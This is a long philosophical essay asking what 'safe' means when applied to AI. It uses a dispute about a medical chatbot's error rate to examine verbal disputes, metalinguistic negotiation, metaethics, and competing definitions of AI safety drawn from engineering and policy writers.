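Chalmers describes the same difficulty with a Kantian, who judges acts by duties, and a consequentialist, who judges them by their results. If they can't use the word "right", they will argue about what people ought to do. If they also can't use "ought" or any other moral word, they can no longer say what they disagree about, and they may agree about every nonmoral feature of the act. By the method's rule, their dispute should count as verbal, but Chalmers thinks they have just run out of vocabulary. If a language had only one moral word,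 speakers who lost it couldn't state their moral disputes, but that wouldn't show that the disputes had been about the word.

He calls a dispute bedrock when it is substantive and no dispute in more basic terms underlies it. His other main example is whether mice are conscious, since two people could agree about everything a mouse's brain and body do and still disagree about whether it experiences anything. He warns that people can rarely justify calling a dispute bedrock. If two people agreed about a vehicle's wheels, engine, history and use, nobody would believe they still disagreed deeply about whether it was a car.

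"Safe" seems to be like "car" here. If two people agree about whom a chatbot harms, how often and how badly, how sure anyone can be of this, and whether anyone should release it or use it, it is hard to see what they could still disagree about except the word. A dispute about safety may lead to a bedrock dispute, but that dispute is about what people ought to do.

Philosophers disagree about whether "ought" is bedrock. Chalmers lists certain moral and epistemic "oughts" among his candidates, but says he has no foolproof way to identify bedrock concepts. One sign is that a concept is often needed to analyze other concepts but is hard to analyze itself. Some philosophers would start from "right" or "good" instead. Some moral subjectivists think no moral concept is bedrock, and that people who agree on the nonmoral facts and still argue about morals are having a verbal dispute that depends on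 whose preferences are in question.

A and D shouldn't assume too quickly that they have reached bedrock. D may think that 3 in 10,000 is too many because she expects patients to consult the chatbot instead of a doctor, while A expects them to consult it instead of nobody. A and D should look into what patients will do before they argue about principles. Even at bedrock they could still give each other reasons, because Chalmers claims only that their disagreement couldn't be stated in simpler words.

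Cohnitz thinks Chalmers is too quick to count fundamental disputes as substantive. He borrows a case from Chalmers in which humans and Martians look at two apples on a table. The humans count two objects. The Martians count three, because they treat any two things taken together as a further object. The two groups could agree that there are two "h-objects" and three "m-objects". But each may then insist that its own count covers what really exists, and if each has its own primitive concept of existence, neither can explain it to the other in simpler words. Chalmers's method would classify this dispute as substantive. Cohnitz calls it a deep conceptual disagreement, because it comes from a difference in meaning but no distinction the parties can draw will end it.

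Cohnitz writes about logic and existence, but the same could be true of "ought". When A and D have no other words left for their disagreement, they may share a concept and disagree about how it applies, or they may have had different concepts all along. The method can't show which, and Cohnitz admits that finding out would take independent evidence. The answer matters less for the decision about the chatbot than for the apple example, because the humans and the Martians can each go on counting in their own way, while the company has to either release the chatbot or hold it back.

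### Does the ban remove too much?

Vermeulen's smaller complaints concern the third step. In his detailed version of the test, Chalmers counts a new dispute as part of the original one if parties who agreed that the new sentence was true would agree that the original was true, and parties who agreed that the new sentence was false would agree that the original was false. Vermeulen points out that the first requirement is too strict, because the parties may disagree about something else as well. Suppose B and C disagree about "The chatbot is safe", and the new sentence is "Dependence is no reason to hold it back". If B came to accept the new sentence, he would call the chatbot safe, but C would still want more testing. Dependence is plainly part of their dispute, yet it fails Chalmers's detailed test. Vermeulen would drop the first requirement. Chalmers also avoids the problem in his slides,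 where he asks only whether resolving the new dispute would partly settle the original one.

She mainly objects that banning a word ends one exchange but leaves the wider debate as confused as before. Her example is an argument about whether the victims of terrorism are always non-combatants. One philosopher uses "terrorism" for political violence against non-combatants, and another for political violence meant to spread fear in a wider community. They can clear up their own misunderstanding by using "terrorism-A" and "terrorism-B", but everyone else will keep saying "terrorism", and the next two philosophers will have the same argument. She calls such disputes vital verbal disputes. She thinks that finding out what the word actually means wouldn't resolve them either, because people would still have to decide whether that meaning draws the most important distinctions. She proposes revising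 the word to suit the purposes of the debate, a method she adapts from the philosopher Rudolf Carnap.

Similarly, A and B could finish their meeting in complete agreement about safe-1 and safe-2, and a newspaper could still report the next day that experts were divided over whether the chatbot was safe. Vermeulen also warns that people who drop a label may seem to have stopped addressing the subject. A report that never uses the word "safe" may be clearer, but a patient who wants to know whether the chatbot is safe may not recognise the answer in it. A and B can still decide what to do with this chatbot, but other people will need terms they can keep using after the meeting.

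Inseparabilists, who think the description in "safe" can't be separated from the evaluation, have a more basic worry. If they are right, banning the word and discussing error rates and release decisions separately may leave out what people were arguing about.

The subscript gambit is open to this objection because it replaces "safe" with fixed definitions. An inseparabilist can say that neither safe-1 nor safe-2 is safety, since a tester couldn't use either to decide what to do with a harm that nobody has thought of yet. The method of elimination is less open to the objection. Chalmers asks only for a sentence that captures some part of the dispute, not one that means the same as the original, and he allows the remaining vocabulary to include value terms. Without "safe", the assessors can still call an answer reckless, say that the company is exploiting lonely people, or ask whether a good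 nurse would have said the same thing. Chalmers also allows that moral disputes might ultimately be about specific virtues and vices, which would suit an inseparabilist.

An inseparabilist could still hold that "safe" itself is bedrock, and that A and B might disagree about safety even if they agreed on everything they can say in other words. To make that plausible, she would have to describe a case in which A and B agree about every harm, how serious it is and what anyone should do about it, but still disagree about something other than how to use the word.

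## Do people who mean different things by "safe" really disagree?

Suppose A calls the medical chatbot safe, meaning that it gives dangerous advice in fewer than 5 of every 10,000 conversations, and D calls it unsafe, meaning that it does so in at least 1 of every 10,000. If the true rate is 3 in 10,000, as the test suggests, both are right. If it followed that they don't disagree, and can't until they settle on one meaning of "safe", that would be a good argument for the definition-first view.

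Many philosophers have reasoned in the opposite direction about the same puzzle with "good" and "right". They observe that people with very different morals plainly disagree, and conclude that these people must mean the same thing by "good".

### The missionary and the islanders

In *The Language of Morals* (1952), R. M. Hare imagined a missionary who lands on an island of cannibals. (Plunkett and Sundell reject the crude stereotype the story relies on, but retell it because it has been so influential.) The islanders have a word that they use as their most general term of praise, as English speakers use "good". The missionary applies "good" to people who are meek and gentle, and the islanders apply their word to people who are bold and collect more scalps than average.

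Hare concluded that the missionary and the islanders mean the same thing by "good", and that its meaning lies in the favourable attitude people express with it. The islanders understand that the missionary is praising people, and are only surprised by whom he praises. If people's use of "good" fixed its meaning, the missionary's word would mean something like "doing no murder" and the islanders' word something like "collecting many scalps". Both sides could then be right about everyone on the island and would have nothing to argue about, which Hare thought was absurd.

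Charles Stevenson had already described this kind of conflict in *Ethics and Language* (1944), where he distinguished disagreement in belief from disagreement in attitude. Two people disagree in belief if one thinks the last train leaves at eleven and the other thinks it leaves at midnight. They disagree in attitude if they plan to have dinner together and want to go to different restaurants. They may agree about the food and prices at both places, but they can't both get what they want.

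Stevenson thought moral disputes usually involve disagreement in both belief and attitude. One friend may prefer the first restaurant only because she believes, wrongly, that the second has nothing for vegetarians. Once she sees the menu, the disagreement in attitude goes away too. He didn't assume this would always happen, since people may also want different things because their temperaments differ.

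A and D disagree in attitude if A wants the company to release the chatbot and D wants it held back. This doesn't settle what a normative disagreement is. Philosophers who think there are moral facts would say that A and D also disagree in belief about how much danger is acceptable.

### From disagreement to shared meaning

Applied to the two assessors, Hare's reasoning goes like this:

1. A and D really disagree when A says "The chatbot is safe" and D says "It isn't".
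2. If they really disagree, what A's sentence literally states must conflict with what D's sentence literally states.
3. The two sentences conflict only if A and D mean the same thing by "safe".
4. So A and D mean the same thing by "safe".

Terence Horgan and Mark Timmons gave the best-known modern version of the argument in the early 1990s. They imagined Moral Twin Earth, a planet just like Earth except that a different natural property causes people to call actions "right" in the way they do. Some philosophers held that a moral word refers to whatever property causes people to use it as they do. If so, "right" refers to different things on the two planets, and an Earthling and a Twin Earthling who argue about whether an action is right are talking past each other. Horgan and Timmons thought that the two would really be disagreeing about morals, so this theory of moral words must be wrong.

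A. J. Ayer accepted the link between disagreement and meaning but did not draw this conclusion. He thought that moral statements only express feelings. He admitted that, on this theory, a man who calls thrift a virtue and a man who calls it a vice do not contradict each other, and he accepted the paradoxical result that people never really dispute questions of value.

The third step isn't quite true, because two sentences can conflict even if the speakers use a word differently. If D called a chatbot safe by her limit of 1 in 10,000 and A called the same chatbot unsafe by his limit of 5 in 10,000, one of them would have to be wrong, since any rate below 1 is also below 5. But Plunkett and Sundell's main objection is to the second step.

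### Disagreeing without a shared meaning

They begin with a purely factual dispute. One person says, "There is one proton in the nucleus of a helium atom", and another replies, "No, there are two." According to a common though contested theory of number words, the first sentence literally means that there is at least one proton. Then both sentences are true, because there are two. But the speakers still disagree, because the first believes there is exactly one and has conveyed this. So people can communicate a disagreement without literally contradicting each other.

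Both speakers in this example use their words in the same way. Plunkett and Sundell argue that people can also disagree when they use a word differently. They imagine two cooks, Oscar and Callie, who have just tasted the same chili. Oscar says it's spicy, and Callie says it's not spicy at all. They agree about what it tastes like. But "spicy", like "tall", applies only above some point on a scale, and nothing in the kitchen has already fixed that point. Oscar sets it lower than Callie does, so both say something true.

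When Oscar calls the chili spicy, he is also arguing that he and Callie should use "spicy" in a way that covers it. Callie thinks they shouldn't, and they can't follow both policies. The choice matters because cooks tend to stop adding spice to a dish once everyone calls it spicy. This is a metalinguistic negotiation, and the disagreement is real even though neither cook has said anything false.

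"Safe" works much like "spicy" when people disagree about a threshold. If hospitals buy chatbots that experts call safe, it matters a great deal which limit people attach to the word. A is arguing for a usage that covers this chatbot, and D for one that excludes it.

A and B disagree about which harms count, not just about where to set a limit on an agreed scale. Their dispute is closer to one the philosopher Peter Ludlow heard on sports radio, about whether the racehorse Secretariat belonged on a list of the greatest athletes of the twentieth century. Everyone knew which races he had won, but one side used "athlete" for people and animals, and the other used it only for people. Plunkett and Sundell suggest that the two sides were arguing over which concept the word should express, probably because they disagreed about whether a horse deserves that kind of recognition.

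The dispute between A and C may also be partly metalinguistic. Some philosophers think the standard for saying that someone "knows" something varies with the situation, and rises when a mistake would have serious consequences. On that view, a cautious speaker who denies that somebody knows the bank will be open on Saturday is pushing for a stricter standard. C may be doing the same when he denies that the test has "shown" the chatbot to be safe.

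People easily confuse the subject of such a dispute with the reason for having it. Plunkett and Sundell give the example of a couple who argue about whether Subarus are good cars because they have to decide which car to buy. Their argument is about the merits of Subarus, even though they are only having it because they need a car. Similarly, A and D may be arguing about how to use "safe" because they have to decide about the release. If D accepted A's use of the word, she could still oppose the release.

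Facts can also help settle an argument about how to use a word. A chef says a tomato isn't a fruit, and a biologist says it is. In a biology class, the biologist's usage is better because it groups things that belong together biologically. Suppose A and D agreed to reserve "safe" for chatbots whose advice patients can follow without checking it. Follow-up studies of patients who followed the advice would then provide evidence about which limit suits the word.

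### Two planets that never meet

Moral Twin Earth is an obvious difficulty for this account. People on the two planets seem to disagree about morals even if they never meet, in which case they can't be negotiating over a word.

Plunkett and Sundell think that people can disagree without ever speaking to each other. In their view, people disagree only if they accept things that make incompatible demands on them, such as conflicting beliefs or plans. Suppose that Bob, from Earth, uses "morally right" to mean "producing the most happiness overall", and Chris, from Twin Earth, uses it to mean "in accordance with Kant's Categorical Imperative", which according to Kant forbids lying. Before they meet, Bob thinks that his concept should guide how people treat each other, and Chris thinks that his should, so they already disagree. If they then meet and argue about whether it is right to lie to make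 people happy, they start negotiating how to use "morally right".

Safety regulators in two countries who have never read each other's rules may define "safe" differently and still disagree about how much danger patients should have to face.

But the explanation relies on the word "should", so it has a problem when people disagree about that word. If Bob and Chris meant different things by "should", they would have to ask how they should use "should", and they couldn't state that question without using the concept in dispute. Plunkett and Sundell therefore allow that Hare's argument may work for the most basic normative words, whichever those are. "Safe" isn't one of them, because people can explain it in terms of harm and what is acceptable. So A and D can disagree without sharing a meaning of "safe", but they may need to share a meaning of "should".

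### Can a fight over a word be about the wrong thing?

Marques (2017), in *What Metalinguistic Negotiations Can't Do*, objects that negotiating over a word is neither sufficient nor necessary for a real dispute about values. She mainly criticizes Tim Sundell's later proposal that words such as "beautiful" and "tasty" have no evaluative meaning of their own, and that people who argue about beauty or taste are negotiating over how to use these words.

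She imagines an art critic who knows little about art and has always refused to praise a woman's excellent paintings, partly because he is sexist. The painter seduces him, and in his infatuation he calls her work beautiful. He now has a motive for using "beautiful" this way and could argue with anyone who objected, but neither his motive nor his arguments would concern the paintings' aesthetic merits. If the meaning of "beautiful" doesn't require people to consider such merits, negotiating over the word isn't enough to make their dispute an aesthetic one.

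Marques's complaint is that nothing in Sundell's account ties "beautiful" to beauty whatever the speaker's motive. The words "light" and "green" do have such a tie to what they describe, so a bribed witness who says that the traffic light was green is still making a claim about the light. Pointing out that people have bad motives for all sorts of statements therefore doesn't answer the complaint.

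This is less of a problem for "safe", because its meaning is tied to harm. A product manager who wants to call the chatbot safe because her bonus depends on the launch is still making a claim about how much harm it might do. She and D could negotiate over what counts as "safe" even if she doesn't care about safety, but their argument about the limit would be a poor one, since nothing D could say about patients would address her reason for wanting a higher limit.

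Marques points to experiments reported in 2016 by Liao, McNally and Meskin to show that negotiation isn't necessary. They found that aesthetic adjectives don't behave like "tall". People need a comparison to decide whether someone is tall, but can call a statue beautiful without taking a standard from the immediate situation. So two people who have never met can agree about a painting's shapes and colours but disagree about whether it is beautiful, without any view on how to use the word. Marques conjectures that the same is true of other evaluative words.

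She is probably right that many disputes about values aren't about words. Plunkett and Sundell could accept this, since in 2013 they claimed only that negotiation was a plausible explanation in a wide range of cases. "Safe" also seems more like "tall" than "beautiful" does, because a knife can be safe for a chef but not for a toddler. If A and D argue about "safe", they may well be negotiating, but they could disagree about whether patients should face this danger without using the word.

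### When one side says it's a matter of fact

Another objection, which the philosopher Herman Cappelen has pressed, is that this account makes people wrong about what they are arguing about. A and D would both say they were arguing about the chatbot, and would probably object if told they were arguing about a word.

Plunkett and Sundell reply that ordinary speakers can't reliably tell whether they are contradicting each other literally or in some less direct way, and that even linguists find this hard. Speakers do know that they disagree, that the disagreement matters, and that it is about how to treat prisoners or season a chili, and all of this can be true of a metalinguistic negotiation. People may also have tactical reasons to resist restating the dispute without the word. For example, a fan of Secretariat wants the horse to get the esteem that goes with being called an athlete.

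In some disputes, at least one side must be wrong about what kind of dispute it is. *Contested Metalinguistic Negotiation* (Rudolph, 2023) discusses the 1619 Project, a collection of essays about slavery and American history that *The New York Times Magazine* published in 2019. In one essay, Nikole Hannah-Jones wrote that the wish to protect slavery was among the primary reasons why "the colonists" declared independence. Five historians wrote to the magazine to demand a correction, insisting that the errors they had found were matters of verifiable fact, not interpretation. Defenders of the essay thought it was a matter of interpretation how many colonists must have had a motive before a writer may attribute it to "the colonists".

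Rudolph assumes that both sides largely agreed on what the colonists thought about slavery. If so, the historians were wrong to call the dispute purely factual, since everyone could have accepted their account of the colonists' motives and still disagreed about the sentence.

She explains this with a simple model. At any point in a conversation, the speakers leave open various ways the world might be and various ways of interpreting their words. Someone who asserts a sentence proposes to rule out every combination of a world and an interpretation that makes the sentence false. To apply this to the chatbot, suppose its true error rate is either 3 or 7 in 10,000, and "safe" means a rate below either 5 or 1 in 10,000.

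| True rate (per 10,000) | "Safe" means below 5 | "Safe" means below 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | Safe | Not safe |
| 7 | Not safe | Not safe |

If everyone has accepted the limit of 5 but nobody knows the rate, a tester who says "It's safe" is telling people that the rate is 3. If everyone knows that the rate is 3 but they haven't agreed on a limit, she is proposing the limit of 5. If they neither know the rate nor agree on a limit, she is doing both, and a listener who objects may not know which part he is objecting to. So to tell whether a dispute about the sentence "The chatbot is safe" is factual, we need to know what the speakers already agree on.

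Rudolph thinks that people can criticise how someone uses a word even when they disagree only about the word. Suppose a developer defined "safe" as "has never injured anyone in our office" and, when critics produced a list of injured patients, replied that they were only arguing about a word. Rudolph would agree with him about that, but on her view the critics could still object if he departed from common usage for no good reason, if his usage made moral harms harder to recognise, if it grouped things in a way that made no scientific sense, or if he had adopted it in bad faith. She gives the example of activists who wanted the word "rape" to cover forced sex within marriage. This went against common usage and the law, but the old definition had made a serious wrong hard to recognise or punish. B could give a similar reason for including dependence in the meaning of "safe", although this would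 depart less from common usage.

Sometimes both sides intend to use a word as the same authority defines it, like the two engineers who both meant "safe" in the ISO/IEC sense. Two people who argue about whether Buffalo is in the American Midwest may both mean the region as the government defines it, in which case they only need to look up the definition.

According to Rudolph, people who insist that a question is factual when it isn't may be conveying that no other way of using the words deserves consideration. She compares them to a parent who says "We don't jump on the bed in our house" to a child who is jumping on the bed. Similarly, a company that says "It is simply a fact that our product is safe" may be trying to make its own limit for what counts as safe look like the only possible one.

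### Is the meaning of "safe" up to each speaker?

Some philosophers still think that people in moral and legal disputes normally mean the same thing by their words, even when they apply them differently. They point out that Plunkett and Sundell treat differences in how people apply a word as evidence that they mean different things by it. If that were the only evidence, people could hardly ever be wrong. A lawyer could define torture as giving sweets to prisoners, and everything he then said about "torture" would be true in his own sense of the word.

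Real lawyers don't treat their definitions this way. Suppose one lawyer thinks waterboarding isn't torture because it doesn't cause pain on the level of organ failure or death, and another thinks it is torture because it causes severe suffering. If the first lawyer learns what waterboarding does to people and changes his mind, he will say that he was wrong about torture, not that he has started using the word for something else. He also expects statutes, precedents and other people's arguments to count for or against his definition, which would make no sense if the word's meaning were up to him. Legal words have to apply to the same things from one case to the next, while nobody minds much if "athlete" includes horses at a racecourse and excludes them elsewhere.

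The same critics doubt that negotiation explains disagreement any better than shared meanings do. Plunkett and Sundell say that people who use "torture" differently disagree over which concept should play a certain role in law and morals. But they probably also differ on what that role is. If so, they may not be disagreeing about the same thing when they argue over which concept should play it, either.

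This second criticism doesn't apply well to A and D. They needn't share an exact idea of what the word "safe" is for, because the company must either release the chatbot or hold it back. If they can state their disagreement in terms of that decision, they have something definite to disagree about. But the point about correction does apply to them. If A lowered his limit from 5 to 1 after reading about the patients who had followed bad advice, he would probably say he had been wrong to call the chatbot safe. That sounds more like learning something about safety than switching to a new definition.

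It is often unclear whether A and D mean the same thing by "safe", and philosophers may have to argue case by case. But A and D can disagree either way, so the idea that people must share a definition before they can disagree does not support the definition-first view.

### What A and D disagree about when they agree on the facts

Suppose A and D have stopped using "safe" and have agreed on how often the chatbot errs, who will use it and what those people would do without it. A still says 3 dangerous answers in 10,000 are acceptable, and D says that is too many. What they now disagree about depends on what moral judgements are and whether anything makes them true, which are questions in metaethics.

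Naturalist realists think that moral facts exist and are natural facts, like facts about health or poverty. On this view, the question about the threshold has an answer, and evidence can bear on it directly. For example, if what is acceptable depends on how well people's needs are met, researchers could compare how patients do under a stricter and a looser limit. A and D would be like two doctors who agree on all of a patient's symptoms but not on whether he is ill, and at least one of them would have drawn the wrong conclusion from the facts they share.

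Moral Twin Earth was meant as an objection to this position. If one natural property guided A's use of "acceptable" and another guided D's, they might both be right, each in their own sense. A naturalist can deny that their uses differ so deeply, or can say with Plunkett and Sundell that A and D disagree about which concept to use. If she gives the second reply, she has to explain whether the question of which concept to use has an answer, and whether that answer is another natural fact.

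Non-naturalist realists agree that either A or D is mistaken, but they don't think that moral facts are natural facts. G. E. Moore's classic argument, from 1903, is that whatever natural property a thing has, people can still sensibly ask whether it is good. Similarly, D can know everything about a chatbot's effects and still sensibly ask whether they are acceptable. No number of test conversations would establish a basic moral principle, but evidence matters when somebody applies one. For example, if it is wrong to expose people to dangers they haven't agreed to, it matters whether patients know how often the chatbot errs, which researchers could find out with a survey. Non-naturalists also argue about the principles themselves, for example by looking for cases in which a principle gives an unacceptable result. Some would call such cases evidence, though not the kind a laboratory can provide.

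Relativists deny that one standard is correct for everyone. Sodoma (2021), in *Moral Relativism, Metalinguistic Negotiation, and the Epistemic Significance of Disagreement*, describes them as holding that what morality requires depends on a system of moral norms, that there are or could be several such systems, that their verdicts conflict, and that they are in some sense on a par. Many relativists are also contextualists about moral language. They think "This is wrong" means roughly "This is wrong by certain standards", usually those of the speaker or the speaker's community.

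If A and D belong to the same community, a relativist can say that one of them is wrong about what its norms allow. Evidence about the community, such as which dangers it already accepts from nurses and medicines, then becomes relevant. ISO/IEC's phrase "the current values of society" fits this view well, although realists can also use it as a practical rule.

Relativists have a harder time explaining disagreement between communities. If A and D really disagree, it seems that one of them must be mistaken, and then their systems aren't on a par. If they don't really disagree, their verdicts don't seem to conflict. Some relativists have said that neither side is mistaken, as when one person likes licorice and another doesn't. Sodoma objects that moral disagreements, unlike disagreements about licorice, seem to give people a reason to think again. The clearest example of a disagreement that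 gives such a reason is when two friends split a restaurant bill equally and one calculates $43 each while the other calculates $45. They should obviously check their sums. Sodoma argues that relativists can do better by treating disputes between communities as metalinguistic negotiations, which needn't all be faultless.

Expressivists think that when A calls the risk acceptable, he is expressing an attitude or a plan rather than describing a fact. A plans to allow releases like this one and D plans to oppose them, and these plans conflict much as the two friends' wishes about dinner do. On this view, no fact about the right threshold makes one of them correct in the way naturalists suppose. Some expressivists still let D call A "wrong", and take her to be expressing her own attitude towards his. Marques also describes hybrid theories, on which people express beliefs and attitudes together.

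Evidence still matters a great deal to expressivists, because people's attitudes depend on what they believe. D's attitude, for example, may depend on whether she expects patients to stop seeing their doctors. But expressivists can't guarantee that two people who agree on all the facts will have the same attitude. If A and D still differ, more testing won't help, though they can appeal to consistency or to each other's sympathy.

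Ayer came closest to treating "normative" as "beyond evidence". He thought that people who seem to argue about values are really arguing about facts, and that once they agree on the facts they have nothing left to argue about. Naturalist realists think no normative question is in principle beyond evidence. Non-naturalists think that reasons can bear on basic principles but experiments cannot. Relativists, and expressivists other than Ayer, allow that people may still disagree even with all the evidence. All these views, including Ayer's, give evidence a large role until the facts are settled.

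## What should "safe" mean when it is said of AI?

A and B can disagree about the medical chatbot without sharing a meaning of "safe", but some meanings may still be better than others. How hospitals, regulators and reporters understand the word affects which dangers they look for. Writers on AI have proposed several meanings. Some change which harms count, and others change the setting or the threshold.

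### From injuries to injustice

In 2016 the psychologist Nick Haslam introduced the term "concept creep" for the gradual widening of harm-related concepts. In the 1970s "bullying" meant children deliberately and repeatedly picking on weaker children. The word later spread to milder behaviour, such as single or unintentional acts, which Haslam calls vertical creep. It also spread to new kinds of behaviour, such as harassment by adults at work, which he calls horizontal creep. Fearnley and Habli argue that "safe" has widened in both ways since people began applying it to AI.

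Fearnley and Habli measure the change against the engineering definition, which counts only damage to health, property and the environment as harm. Damage to health traditionally meant death, injury and severe psychological damage such as trauma. A discussion paper for the UK's 2023 AI Safety Summit also listed bias, unfairness and labour market disruption. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a research organisation, wanted the definition to cover poor working conditions further up the AI supply chain. Other groups define AI safety as protecting humanity from systems it can't control. As examples of vertical creep, Fearnley and Habli cite researchers who want safety tests to measure a chatbot's effect on users' emotional wellbeing.

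Both kinds of creep change which harms count. Vertical creep doesn't necessarily lower the threshold for how much harm is acceptable, since someone could count mild distress as a harm and still tolerate a lot of it.

Human extinction is an odd example of a new kind of harm, since a system that killed everyone would damage human health, which is already on the engineers' list of harms. Fearnley and Habli reply that people who write about extinction also worry that humanity will lose control of its future, which is not on the list. But the system and the standard of proof change more than the kind of harm does, because these writers make claims about machines that nobody has built and that have no accident record.

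Fearnley and Habli's evidence is a set of quotations, so it shows that people use "safe" in these wide senses but not how common that has become. Whether the meaning has widened or narrowed also depends on the starting point. Albergotti (2024) reports in *The risks of expanding the definition of 'AI safety'* that a small group of people worried about catastrophe had the term "AI safety" largely to themselves for most of the previous decade. If we start there, extinction is the original concern and injustice was added later. Alondra Nelson, who led work on the White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, told him that the term had always covered many kinds of harm and that other people were trying to narrow it. Both may be right about different groups, so finding out who used the term first won't tell us what it should mean.

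Fearnley and Habli expect the widening to lead assessors to look at more harms and at how those harms combine, and developers to explain more clearly which harms they mean to prevent and for whom. They also blame it for some of the field's quarrels, and don't say whether it is good overall. John Tasioulas, who directs an institute for AI ethics at Oxford, complained that the summit's declaration had stretched safety to include "Pretty much all values under the sun". Another danger is "safetywashing", or passing off general improvements in a model as progress on safety. If "safe" came to include "accurate and helpful", a company could call almost any upgrade a safety improvement.

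### One field for every harm?

Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *What Is AI Safety?*, ask which concept of AI safety it would be best to have. This is conceptual engineering, the practice of assessing concepts and trying to improve them. They want a concept that explains what the research everyone already calls AI safety has in common, and that helps reduce the harm AI does. They conclude that a research project belongs to AI safety if and only if it aims to prevent or reduce harms from developing or using AI.

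This definition describes a field of research, not a safe system, so it doesn't set an acceptable level of risk. It would lead researchers to consider every kind of harm, but it doesn't cover every moral question about AI. It would mostly exclude research on who may legitimately hold power over others, on justice for people AI has already harmed, and on new forms of political representation.

Harding and Kirk-Giannini think that many researchers would accept this definition if asked, but often work with a narrower one. Some limit the field to catastrophes that future systems might cause. Harding and Kirk-Giannini object that most technical work in the field uses existing systems and applies to small harms as well as large ones. For example, language models produce both hate speech and instructions for making bombs because they learned from text containing both. Under the narrow definition,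 someone who tests today's models would also have to argue that the results carry over to future systems, and in practice the people who make that argument already believe the field is about catastrophes.

Others treat AI safety as a branch of safety engineering. This definition would exclude proposals to license the developers of large models and philosophical work on whether intelligent machines would tend to seek power, because neither uses engineering methods.

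Harding and Kirk-Giannini compare three imaginary research communities to show that the broad concept would reduce harm. The first backs whatever projects it expects to prevent the most harm from AI, the second considers only future catastrophes, and the third considers only engineering projects. They conclude that the first would probably prevent the most harm. But this follows almost automatically from how they describe that community, since one that picks from every available project on merit should do at least as well as one that rules some out in advance. Real researchers might not choose projects on merit just because they had adopted a broad definition. They might spread their money evenly or work on whatever is in the news. Harding and Kirk-Giannini offer no evidence about how real funders behave.

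They consider the worry that work on catastrophes would suffer. They reply that it would still come first if it did the most good, but they suspect it wouldn't. Someone who thinks AI may well kill everyone will expect the opposite, so this conceptual disagreement depends partly on a forecast.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned about extinction for more than a decade, wants the word to keep a narrow meaning. He told Albergotti that preventing AI from killing everyone and getting banks' AI systems to make fair loans are different problems and need different names. He also suspects that some people who study bias want to broaden the word to end work on extinction. Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, which has long focused on such risks, advises people worried about deepfakes to call the problem "deepfakes".

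Albergotti compares AI safety to the US agency that protects workers from physical harm. He asks readers to imagine that it also had to prevent discrimination, retrain people who had lost their jobs and cut carbon emissions. No agency could do all of those jobs well, and political fights over discrimination might damage the agency's work on injuries.

Yudkowsky's argument is about who should do which job, and governments can divide up the work whatever they call it. A hospital has separate cardiology and orthopaedics departments, though both practise medicine. He is right that different problems often need different names, but that doesn't determine which problem should keep the name "safety". Both sides want the name because it attracts money and attention, so their dispute is partly a metalinguistic negotiation over what the word should mean.

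### Safe in use

Other critics think both sides are talking about the wrong thing. In system safety, a branch of engineering that developed around complex technology, safety is a property of a whole system in use, including its operators, users and procedures. Dobbe (2025), in *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms*, applies this idea to the *International AI Safety Report*, in which 96 experts defined the safety of an AI system as "the property of avoiding harmful outputs". Dobbe objects that this definition makes safety sound like reliability, which a single component can have.

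Reliability isn't enough for safety, because an accurate facial recognition system can reliably help someone persecute a minority. It isn't necessary either. Weather forecasts are sometimes wrong, but flying remains safe because airlines update the forecasts with live measurements and train pilots for sudden changes.

Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026), in *Unsafe at any AUC*, add that accidents can happen even when every part works as specified. Boeing told regulators that a new subsystem in its 737 MAX-8 airliner had already performed well in a military tanker. But the airliner's version differed in important ways that nobody had explained to the pilots, and a series of fatal accidents followed. In another example, a model used past healthcare spending to estimate how much care patients needed. Black patients in the US spend less than white patients with equivalent conditions, so the model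 underestimated their needs, and could have done so even if it had predicted spending perfectly.

In *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, Khlaaf (2023) classes alignment, the effort to make an AI system's goals and behaviour match human values, as a system requirement rather than a safety requirement. A system requirement states what a system is meant to do. For example, a self-driving car must get into the right lane before it turns. A safety requirement limits the harm the car may do along the way. It might forbid the car to change lanes if that would force another driver to brake or swerve harder than a set limit. A car that gets into the right lane by forcing another driver to brake too hard meets the system requirement but breaks the safety requirement.

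Khlaaf is right that a system can do what its designers intended and still hurt people, and many alignment researchers agree with her. Harding and Kirk-Giannini quote the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, one of the field's early organisations, which worried about systems whose assigned objectives "don't fully capture our real objectives". Like Khlaaf, its researchers thought a system could follow its instructions and cause a disaster, so the two sides are partly arguing about what "alignment" means. Khlaaf also argues that even a system with good goals can fail in ways nobody expected, so somebody still has to look for hazards. That point doesn't depend on how "alignment" is defined.

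These critics mainly want safety claims to be specific about the system and the setting. Khlaaf asks developers to describe an operational design domain, a term from automated driving for the conditions in which a system is designed to behave properly. She thinks that without one, a general-purpose model has too many possible uses for anyone to assess its risks.

Dobbe goes further and calls "Safe General-Purpose AI" an oxymoron. He is right that "this model is safe" is incomplete until somebody names a setting, but that doesn't make "safe general-purpose AI" contradictory. A kitchen knife has many uses too, and a developer could claim that a model is safe in every reasonably foreseeable use. Dobbe also argues that these models are too complex and opaque for anyone to justify such a claim. He relies on the history of software, in which no physical material limited programmers, so they kept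 adding features until nobody understood the result. He may well be right, but this is an empirical claim, and a better way of understanding the models would count against it.

Kroll and colleagues also refuse to discuss the risk that hypothetical future AI might pose in itself. The idea that safety belongs to a system in use doesn't require that refusal, since engineers routinely assess a plant before anyone builds it. To rule out future systems, they would need to argue that nobody knows enough about such systems to assess their risks.

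Khlaaf and Myers West (2025), in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, are more concerned with who sets the threshold. They accuse AI companies of "safety revisionism", which means replacing the established methods and terms of safety engineering with vaguer ones. Engineers traditionally use a safety case to show that a system meets a limit already set. Khlaaf and Myers West say that Google DeepMind's framework uses safety cases to set the limit, so the people who build a system also decide how much danger the public should accept. They want democratic institutions to decide that. But returning to the engineers' terms wouldn't be enough, because the ISO/IEC definition doesn't specify who should decide what is tolerable.

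### A very low bar

An artificial general intelligence (AGI) would be able to do most of the intellectual work that people can. In *What does it mean for an AGI to be 'safe'?*, So8res (2022) would call an AGI safe if it had at most a 50% chance of killing over a billion people once deployed. So8res is Nate Soares, who then ran the Machine Intelligence Research Institute.

This changes both the harm and the threshold. At Soares's limit, the expected number of deaths would be at least half a billion, or about one person in sixteen. Khlaaf and Myers West report that Chauncey Starr, a pioneer of risk analysis, proposed an upper limit for nuclear power of about one death per 10,000 people a year. Soares's limit allows more than 600 times as many deaths from a single decision.

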